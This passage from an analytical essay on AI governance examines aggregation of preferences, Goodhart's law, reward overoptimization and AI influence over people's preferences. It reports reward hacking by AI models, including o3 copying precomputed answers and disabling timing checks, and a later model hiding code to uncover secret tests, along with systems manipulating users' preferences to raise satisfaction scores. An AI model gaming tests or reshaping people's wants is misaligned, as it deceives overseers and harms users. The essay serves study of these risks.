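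U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is a fixed weight for that person, and so on. The weighted utilities have to be simply added together. If a coin toss decides between two policies, each person's utility is halfway between its values under the two policies, and society's utility has to be halfway too. Squaring people's utilities before adding them would break that match.

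Neither the theorem nor people's choices can determine the weights. The unit of utility is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we divide all the utilities of the 40 losers by 20, they still make the same choices, including about gambles, so their choices can't show which scale is right. But each of them now loses only 0.5, and A's total rises from −340 to +40.

Harsanyi proposed equal weights. He imagined someone who must choose a policy knowing she has an equal chance of being any member of society. On average, A is worth −3.4 to her and B is worth 0, so she picks B. This is an appealing picture of impartiality, but it doesn't provide a unit for comparing people's interests, because she has to put all hundred people on a common scale before she can take the average. She might also refuse to go by averages when she could lose her home.

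In practice, rough comparisons are often enough. B has the higher total whenever each loser loses more than 1.5 times what each winner gains, and losing a home clearly passes that threshold, even without a precise scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a similar case, in which one person avoids the inconvenience of wearing a mask and another becomes severely ill as a result. Close cases are harder, such as weighing one family's farm against another family's job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any such comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide, and that even a single person may be unable to rank two very different lives.

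More recent proposals also leave open how to combine people's interests. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) suggest that a system affecting everyone should follow the "will of humanity". They define this as every person's considered judgements about all possible futures, and represent it as a matrix with a row for each person. They acknowledge that making a decision from the matrix requires a way of combining the rows, but take no firm position on which way is right.

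### How AI training already counts votes

Developers of chatbots have to combine people's preferences too, and they often do it without choosing a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from those comparisons, and the chatbot then trains to get high scores. The standard method assumes that a person picks answer a over answer b with probability

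e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u is the score. It fits a single set of scores to everybody's comparisons, as if they all came from one slightly erratic person.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the comparisons come from people who disagree, preference training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. In the example above, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B, so preference training would rank A first despite its total of −340. The comparisons record which option each person prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method limited to such data can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

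Borda counts also depend on which options people are asked about. Suppose the developers add policy C, which makes everyone worse off by 1. The 60 now rank the policies A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, but B wins 40 per cent of those against A and all of those against C, an average of 70 per cent, so B comes first. C is worse than B for everyone, yet including it changes the winner from A to B. Arrow's last condition rules out this kind of effect.

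The 60 can reverse the result by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A ranks first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback have an incentive to misreport in this way. A governor that learned its objective from billions of people would give them a much stronger incentive to lie than a chatbot does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. As a result, some poorer students never learn how they could pay for college, while richer students gain only a little convenience. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, but the researchers caution that catering to people with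 the most extreme preferences could be dangerous in other settings.

"Distributional Preference Learning" proposes training the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, which shows where people disagree. When trained on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A version that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so for 13 per cent, and was almost as good at recognising helpful answers. A governor could use a similar method to notice that a popular policy would be terrible for a minority, though how much weight to give the low end would still be a moral choice.

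Another response is to stop averaging people's preferences. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses Arrow's theorem only to argue that no way of combining preferences is neutral, and accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply to preference training. Gârbacea considers a case where 60 per cent of people want direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats. A chatbot can give each person the kind they like. Personalising works well when one person's choice has little effect on anyone else, and a governor could do the same with school timetables or the wording of tax letters. It could not do this when deciding whether to build a dam that would flood a valley, because everyone affected has to live with the same decision.

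### What should go into the sum

The builders also have to decide which facts about people the governor should count. Suppose a dam would secure a city's water supply and flood a valley where 400 people live. The simplest approach is to go by what people want now, but their answers depend heavily on the question. A city resident asked whether she would like more reliable water will say yes, though she might oppose the dam if someone asked her about the villagers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from judgements about what is best all things considered, and note that developers often mix them up. Present preferences also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that current training methods fix the preference data when developers collect them, and that the deployed model keeps acting on those preferences. A dam chosen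 this way would also affect later residents, whose preferences were never collected.

The governor could instead follow informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more. If the city's residents didn't know that the reservoir would fill with silt in forty years, their support for the dam shouldn't count for much. This corrects for factual mistakes, but people's preferences also change for reasons other than learning facts. A villager who moves to the city may come to love it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that after changes of this kind, neither the earlier nor the later preferences are necessarily better informed. They also point out that people adapt to bad conditions, so someone who has never had a choice of work may not ask for one. Deciding which preferences to follow is even harder if the governor itself causes them to change.

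In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went further by proposing that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It should act where those improved wishes agree. This would avoid fixing today's moral errors in place. An eighteenth-century version, for example, might have opposed slavery even if many people at the time accepted it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is far from clear how to put this into practice. Nobody could check the result either, because the improved people do not exist. If the governor announced that wiser villagers would welcome the flood, the actual villagers could not tell whether it was right, just as Byerley in Asimov's story could not tell a benevolent Machine from a faulty one. The improved wishes might also agree on too little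 to guide the governor.

A governor that aimed at welfare could look at health, length of life and freedom from pain without asking people what they want. It might find that the villagers would do better in new flats near a hospital. This approach helps infants, who cannot state preferences, and people who have learned to expect too little. The main objection is that it lets the governor override everyone for their own good, based on a theory of the good life that many of them reject. Measuring welfare also introduces its own errors.

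Rights, by contrast, rule out some policies before any adding up begins. If the villagers have a right to stay in their homes, the governor needs their consent, however large the city's gain. In the earlier example, a right not to lose one's home would block policy A without anyone comparing utilities. In a milder case from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users might enjoy a chatbot that copies published stories, but copyright holders could have a veto. But rights conflict. The city's residents may claim a right to drinking water, and nearly every large construction project carries some risk of killing a worker. If the right not to be killed is absolute, almost no large project can go ahead, and if small enough risks are allowed, the governor must again weigh risks against benefits. Rights also don't determine which of the permitted policies is best.

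Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should instead follow the norms of their social role, as negotiated by the people affected. They regard preferences as evidence about people's values. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. In the case of the dam, a water authority might have to publish its reasons, hear the villagers' objections and pay compensation. People might agree on those duties even if they could never agree on how many commutes are worth a home.

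Nobody has negotiated norms for ruling a planet, though, and those inherited for kings and emperors are not encouraging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not offer their approach as a way to build such a ruler. They reject a singleton that maximises humanity's combined preferences, partly because planning on that scale is so hard and partly because no developer has an incentive to build an impartial one. They think a tyranny of its creators' values is more likely. They prefer many AI systems with different jobs, so that people who disagree can often use separate ones, which people under a single governor could not do.

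Of these targets, rights and role norms seem the safest for a system with so much power, because they limit the damage a mistake in the weights can do. They would probably have to come first, and the governor would then use some measure of welfare or informed preferences to choose among the policies they allow. But the builders would still have to write the list of rights, and people who disagreed with the list would have to live under it.

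### A rule that won votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test by DeepMind researchers of whether an AI could design a policy that people would vote for. Groups of four people played an investment game online for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of 2 to 10 coins each. Players chose how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a redistribution rule shared it out. Under an equal split, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and still taking a share of what the others put in.

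The AI's rule competed with three rules that people had designed. If the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the other three players each put in both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | How it shares the fund | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
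| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their coins that players contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a redistribution rule that would win as many of these virtual players' votes as possible, tested it on real people, and used the new data to improve the virtual players. The resulting rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it in effect punished free riders by paying almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins.

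New players tried the AI's rule and a rival for ten rounds each and then voted on which to play again. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian rule and 55 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. When starting wealth was most unequal, the AI's rule had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to redistribute the money themselves, and paid them for each vote they won. Players preferred the AI's rule to the former players' decisions by 63 per cent to 37.

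The AI needed data on real people, as a further comparison shows. Koster and colleagues trained a second AI on virtual players who maximised their own winnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who were a majority. But the rich players soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up with less, and 57 per cent of voters preferred the original AI's rule. The rich players were protected because they could withhold their coins. The 40 losers under policy A have no such protection, and an AI trained only to win votes would choose A.

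The experiment is good evidence that an AI can find a popular rule for a narrow problem, but it provides very little evidence about running a state. The game took less than half an hour and paid at most £8. All the players wanted coins, so the AI never had to weigh a harvest against a wetland. The players tried both rules before voting, whereas citizens rarely get to try two constitutions. The researchers chose votes as the objective and could switch the AI off. Koster and colleagues recognise the danger of a tyranny of the majority and explicitly deny that their results support "AI government". They see the method as a way to develop policies that elected people would then adopt or reject.

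### Governing without an agreed target

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, by the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann (2026), takes these difficulties as a reason to doubt that AI could ever be aligned with human values in general. Großmann separates three problems. People disagree about what the AI should aim for. Even if they agreed, it would be hard to find out what they want and what an action will lead to. And that aim changes as societies change, sometimes because of the AI itself. He illustrates the second problem with an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. The work seems harmless, but if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar bond, the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon, so whether the AI should have helped depends on a fact that nobody knew at the time.

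Großmann accepts that AI can meet narrow, well-specified goals. He also considers a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, which avoids having to find the one correct set of values. He finds this more plausible but replies that it moves the problem to deciding which process is fair. It does, but that may still be progress, because people who disagree about the dam can often agree that the villagers should get a hearing.

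A more serious reply is that human governments have no unique, static target either. Arrow's theorem applies to parliaments as much as to machines, and governments build sewers and run schools without having worked out Harsanyi's weights. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) agree that humanity has no coherent objective, but note that life expectancy and productivity have risen anyway. They credit technology and institutions that let societies function despite disagreement.

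Sornette and colleagues doubt this would carry over easily to a world run with advanced AI. They argue that societies could live with contradictory goals because consequences arrived slowly, institutions were cumbersome, and different parts of life were only loosely connected. The effects of bad policies could take decades to unfold and often stayed local. AI speeds up decisions and ties these parts of life together, so conflicts that people used to put off would have to be resolved immediately. The argument is historical and has no measurements behind it, but it fits a single governor well because such a governor would apply the same weights everywhere at once.

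The lack of a unique target does not make an AI governor impossible, but the comparison with human governments offers limited reassurance because they do not apply one set of weights for long. The villagers who lose a vote on the dam may win the next election, and a neighbouring country may decide a similar case the other way. An AI governor could imitate some of this by considering several possible objectives and acting only when they all favour the same action, as they would on preventing a famine. It would then leave many disputes to local votes. But it could not stay out of all of them, because the city may run dry if the dam is never built. When the objectives conflicted in such a case, the governor would have to choose between them, and the people who lost could not elect a different governor.

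## How a measurable goal comes apart from what people need

Even if the people along the river settled all these disputes and agreed that every household should have enough safe water, the governor would need a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as the number of households that don't report a shortage. The governor could raise that number by repairing a burst main, which would give people water. It could also raise it for less money by making the complaint form so long that fewer people complete it, even though they would still be short of water.

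The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy in the 1970s. Statistical regularities tended to break down once policymakers used them for control, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised the point to say that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This rule of thumb, known as Goodhart's law, covers several different failures.

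### Hospitals, tests and cobras

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail when it is used as a target. The mildest is "regressional". Suppose a health ministry gives extra money to the hospitals with the best survival figures each year. Some of these are good hospitals and some had a lucky year. If luck varies as much as quality does, a hospital that scores ten points above the mean is, on average, only five points better than the mean. No inexact measure avoids this, but the ministry still funds better hospitals than it would by drawing lots. It can also allow for luck when it reads the figures, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to beat.

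In the "extremal" variant, pursuing a high score leads to conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. A water authority might notice that homes using less water have fewer leaks, and set out to minimise use. Cutting use from 200 litres per person a day to 130 mostly means mending pipes, but at 20 litres people stop washing. The authority's records would not show this harm in advance, because no ordinary home had ever used so little.

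"Causal" failures happen when the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. This raises their marks but makes the marks a worse measure of what the pupils know, and if the teacher alters the marks directly, they no longer measure it at all.

The fourth variant, "adversarial", involves someone else with different aims. In a well-known story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. The psychologist Donald Campbell made the general point, now known as Campbell's law, that the more a social indicator matters for decisions, the more people will corrupt it. An AI governor would face this problem from its citizens, as any planner does. Its builders would also face it from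 the governor, because they would be rewarding it for raising a number, which it could do without achieving what they wanted.

Some proxies remain useful even when a system pushes hard to raise them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that this depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. Errors might be distributed like people's heights, where nobody is ten times the average, or like their wealth, where a few people have thousands of times the average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyzed the case where both the true benefit and the error follow a bell curve, as heights do. If the benefit has four times the variance of the error and the two are unrelated, policies that score above 100 are worth about 80 on average. Choosing policies with higher scores still increases the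 true benefit on average, but by less than the increase in score.

When errors are distributed like wealth, the very highest scores come mostly from enormous errors. Pushing the score up may then achieve nothing or do harm. In one example that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, big errors tend to go with small benefits, and the expected benefit shrinks towards zero as the score rises. The forty-page form is this kind of error, because it could produce a perfect score in a city with no water. A governor that compared a few familiar policies might never find it, but one that searched millions probably would.

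### What happens to the things nobody counts

A measure can also leave out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A machine pursues an objective that gives weight to only some of these attributes.

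Their first theorem is that if the machine reaches a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could raise its score by moving some resources from it to a counted attribute, so the state would not be final. This happens even if the machine has no hostility towards the omitted attributes.

Driving an omitted attribute to its lowest level might be harmless if the attribute is trivial, such as the number of ornamental fountains. A second theorem gives the conditions for real damage. A large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, every fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off, whichever attributes it includes and however the machine pursues it. How much worse depends on how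 far the omitted attribute can fall. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds, since each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it takes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows what happens from an invented starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

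| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small cut in diversity frees enough resources to add about seven times as much revenue, so the system does a lot of good. By the midpoint, each unit of diversity given up adds only one unit of revenue. After that, each gain in revenue is smaller than the loss in diversity, and people end up worse off than when they started, even though the score has risen throughout. A governor that counted harvests and household water but left out wetlands and village life could follow the same path, and for years its critics would seem to be wrong.

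Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work. One is to limit the machine's impact, so that it may raise the counted attributes but must leave the others unchanged. Every gain in score is then a real gain. But in the example there would be no gain, because all the resources are already in use and the system may not change diversity or well-being. The builders would also have to protect a long list of things they had been unable to write down.

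Another remedy is to keep changing the objective. People tell the machine to pursue whichever attributes yield the most for the resources they take in the present state, let it run for a short time, and then choose again. In the example, they would start with revenue and engagement and stop at the midpoint. The proof assumes that the machine wastes nothing, so everything it takes from diversity goes to revenue. Without that assumption, people can guarantee against a loss only by switching the machine off immediately.

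Combining the remedies gives the best result. People pick the attribute that yields the most and the one that yields the least, and freeze the rest. If they pick revenue and diversity, the values change from 1 and 7 to 5 each. Doing the same with engagement and well-being raises true value to 20, the maximum.

These proofs apply only if the machine does not change the world faster than people can react and does not hinder them from changing its objective. People could hold an administrator to both conditions, but not a governor. A governor would have to revise its own objective, and it could not tell from that objective that the wetlands were missing.

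### Measuring the gap

The same rise and fall appears in real AI systems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in chatbots in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its ratings. They then optimised a chatbot to score highly on a proxy and tracked how its answers scored on the gold model.

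They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Reinforcement learning instead changes the chatbot itself. In both cases the proxy's score went up while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from its original ones (the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α is the initial benefit of optimising and β is the rate at which that benefit erodes. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain from best-of-n sampling would peak at d = 2 and be gone by d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up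 to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more data reduced the problem. Making the chatbot larger neither eliminated it nor made it worse. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to extremal failures. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits newer methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model.

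The experiment is artificial because the gold model only imitates human judgement. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, so the curves may not hold for stronger ones. But the experiment shows why it is hard to stop at the right moment. The researchers could see where the gold score peaked because they had both scores, while the builders of a governor would have only the proxy, which would still be rising when they needed to stop. According to a calculation in the paper, fresh human judgements along the way should help, though Gao and colleagues did not test this.

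### Systems that tamper with the test

Newer systems can interfere with the scoring. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system finds an unintended shortcut to a high score without doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, gives many examples from tests of OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, METR asked o3 to write a program that would do a calculation quickly. The program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

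METR caught o3 cheating like this in 0.7 per cent of runs on one broad set of tasks. Cheating was over 43 times more common on a set of research tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks were also harder. It cheated in every run of one research task. METR thinks it may have missed other cases.

A year later, cheating left METR (2026) unable to put a reliable figure on the ability of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test, which consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR works out the length of task that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol the answer depended on what METR did with the runs in which it caught the model cheating:

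| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure for the model is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation that the model sometimes cheats, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

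These were coding tests, and METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign and easy to spot. People who knew the tasks spotted it by reading through what the models had done. OpenAI also had to approve METR's 2026 report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. If a governor reported that 99 per cent of homes had enough water, somebody would similarly have to decide whether to count households that had given up on the form. Inspectors would need the governor's permission to see the records.

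### The coin at the end of the level

Even if the measure were perfect, an AI system might not adopt the objective its builders scored it on. It may instead adopt a different one that earned the same score in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

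The reward in this experiment was correct, because the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But getting the coin and going to that spot earned identical rewards in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one they meant. The agent still navigated the game competently, but it went to the wrong place.

A governor trained in provinces where full reservoirs and supplied households always went together might similarly learn to keep the reservoirs full rather than the households supplied. Nobody could tell in an ordinary year, but in a severe drought it would hold the water back while the taps ran dry. More tests in ordinary years would not reveal the mistake. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues more generally that a good benchmark result on a fixed sample of conditions cannot show how a system will perform when conditions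 change. Conditions would change greatly if an AI took control of the planet.

The experiment shows that misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often it would happen in a system trained on far more varied experience. Bengio and colleagues list more diverse training among the promising remedies. In the game, the obvious fix is to move the coin around during training, but somebody has to realise that the coin's position matters. The builders of an AI governor would have to think of every pair of things that had always occurred together in the past but might one day occur separately.

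### One mistake everywhere

Human governments also chase bad targets. Nobody has measured how much worse this would be under a single governor, so we can only reason about it. Suppose a hundred countries each choose a way to measure water supply, and each has a 5 per cent chance of choosing a disastrous one. If they choose independently, about five countries will have a disaster, and the chance that all hundred will is almost zero. A single governor with the same 5 per cent risk, using one measure everywhere, would cause either no disasters or a hundred, though the average would still be five. If the governor cut the risk to 1 per cent, the average would fall to one, and somebody who cared only about averages should prefer it.

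The average doesn't account for what happens after a mistake. If five countries out of a hundred run short of water, the other ninety-five can supply them and show them a better policy. A singleton, as Bostrom pointed out, has no society outside it. If groundwater fell everywhere at once, people would have no better-run country to compare with and might reasonably blame the weather. The difference is smaller in practice, because governments copy one another's targets and so share some of their mistakes.

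A governor could create its own comparisons by introducing each policy in a random half of the valleys first. This would give it better evidence than most governments have now, but only about the things it measured. If it compared valleys by the number of reported shortages, the valleys with the forty-page form would appear to do best because fewer people there would report shortages. A rival state, an audit office or a newspaper is useful partly because it measures something different. The governor could set up an audit office that chose its own measures, but the governor would still decide what to do about the findings.

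Some losses are also permanent. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, people who notice at the end that diversity and well-being have fallen to zero can change the objective and get back to a true value of 20. If well-being could not recover, the best they could ever do would be to raise the other three to about 5.8 each, a total of 17.3. The extinction of a language or species is a loss of this kind. A country that has drained its last marsh can bring back the plants and birds from a neighbour, if that neighbour had a different objective and kept them. A sole governor has no such neighbour, so it has to notice what its objective omits before the damage is complete, and it has fewer ways to notice.

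### Knowing what people meant

One objection is that a system clever enough to run a planet would surely realise that nobody wanted a forty-page form. This has some force, because ignorance explains some older failures. METR mentions an AI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The AI had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. A system that understands its instructions will not make that kind of mistake.

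But a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. A tax adviser may know exactly what parliament intended with a tax relief and use that knowledge to find a way round it. After o3 had planned to copy the answer in METR's timing test, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it replied "no" every time.

Instructions did not help much either. On another task, METR told o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. The experiment was small and used a single task, and METR accepts that o3 may have recognised the situation as contrived. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its shortcuts were what the user wanted. Still, human testers could earn money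 for high scores on METR's tasks, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way.

A system can know that its builders don't want it to cheat and still cheat, because training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. A system that understands the task well is also good at finding shortcuts. The builders could try to reward good intentions directly, but they would have to judge those intentions from what the system said and did, so it could score well by convincing them that it meant well. METR thinks that more training in following instructions, across more varied situations, might be enough to stop the cheating. It also warns that punishing a system whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

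Good behaviour is hard to interpret. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that testers would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. If an AI governor had a spotless record, its subjects would not know whether it was behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour, and they would have no second governor to compare it with.

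## Why a governor scored on satisfaction gains by changing people

A forty-page complaint form could earn the governor a perfect score by deterring complaints, but people would still be short of water and unhappy about it. The governor could get the same score without the form by persuading people not to mind the shortage. It might convince a city that one bath a week is normal and that washing every day is a bad habit. Households would then sincerely report no shortage, even though they had no more water than before.

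The computer scientist Stuart Russell concluded in 2019 that a system rewarded for satisfying people's future preferences can earn more by making those preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training has rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat better. The assistant therefore soothes her, and she ends up eating badly. She is truly satisfied with this outcome, though it might have horrified her when she made the request.

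### A model in which people can change

Researchers usually describe a system that acts over time with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system collects a reward. The standard model has one fixed rule for rewards, so a given delivery of water to a given city earns as much in year thirty as in year one. Carroll and colleagues built a version in which the person who judges the results can change as well. They call it a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, and write it as ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

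- S is the set of states the world can be in, such as how much water each household has.
- Θ is the set of mental states the person can be in. Each mental state θ includes whatever affects her judgement, such as her wants, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the world and the person will next be in states sₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁, if they are now in sₜ and θₜ and the system takes action aₜ.
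- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that a person in mental state θ gives to that step.

T covers the world and the person together, so a single action can change either or both. The θ on R means that the same event can get different scores in different mental states. An evening without running water might score −5 for somebody used to a nightly shower and 0 for somebody who has never had one.

The DR-MDP leaves open whose judgement counts, so the builders have to choose. Under "real-time reward", each moment counts as the person judges it at the time:

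R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The sum has H terms, where H is the optimisation horizon. The person as she is at the start judges the first step, the person she has become by then judges the second, and so on.

A governor that asks everyone each year how satisfied they are and adds up the answers is using real-time reward. This is a natural choice for a government, since it would seem odd to judge this year's water supply by what people wanted thirty years ago. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already use roughly this objective, because they add up clicks, and each click depends on the user's state of mind at the time.

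A DR-MDP describes one person. Carroll and colleagues think it would adapt easily to a whole society, with the combined preferences of its members in place of one person's, but they leave that for later work. For a governor, θ would have to describe billions of people, and the builders would again have to decide how much weight each person gets. The argument about influence holds for any weights, as long as the people the governor can change get more than zero.

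### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories or leaves him alone. Seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his usual self as soon as the system leaves him alone. The usual Bob rates being shown the theories at −100, and the converted Bob rates it at +100.

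The usual Bob judges the first showing, because he is still himself when it happens. The converted Bob judges all the later ones. A system that influences him at all H steps therefore scores

−100 + 100(H − 1)

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the system would earn by leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues give values for that in a second example, which they describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. There, leaving the person alone earns 10 from her original self and −100 from her changed self. Applying those values to Bob gives these totals:

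| Steps (H) | Influence Bob every time | Leave Bob alone every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone from three steps onwards. The exact value of leaving him alone makes little difference. If it were 0, the two options would tie at two steps and influence would still score higher at three.

The usual Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. But his objection counts only once, while the converted Bob's approval counts at every later step. A single vote at the end would protect the usual Bob even less, because the converted Bob would then judge everything, including the first showing. The system would score higher by influencing him even with a horizon of one step. A governor that answered only to a referendum after thirty years would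 have this incentive to change people.

A defender of real-time reward might say that the system is right to convert Bob. If the scores are correct, he loses 100 once and gains 100 at every step afterwards, so he is better off overall. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the value of a life is the sum of its moments and that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale, both of which are disputed. The defender could also say the scores are wrong, because if Bob dreaded conversion, his −100 would be lower the more steps he stood to lose. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep adjusting their scores without end.

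Another example from Carroll and colleagues makes real-time reward harder to defend. A person in her original state gives a score of 5 when the system leaves her alone and 0 when it influences her. In her changed state, she gives 25 when left alone and 20 when influenced. She prefers being left alone by 5 points in both states. Over ten steps, leaving her alone totals 50, while influencing her nine times and then stopping totals 185, because her changed self scores both options higher.

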